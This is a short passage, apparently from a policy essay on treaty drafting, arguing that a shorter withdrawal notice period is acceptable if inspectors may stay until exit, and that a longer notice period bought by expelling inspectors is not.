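Drafters can also trade one set of rules against the other. If a government objects to the 12-month notice period, they could agree to four months, provided inspectors stay throughout any dispute and until the day of exit. Four months under observation would give the other parties a real warning. Drafters should refuse an offer of 12 months' notice in return for the right to send inspectors home.
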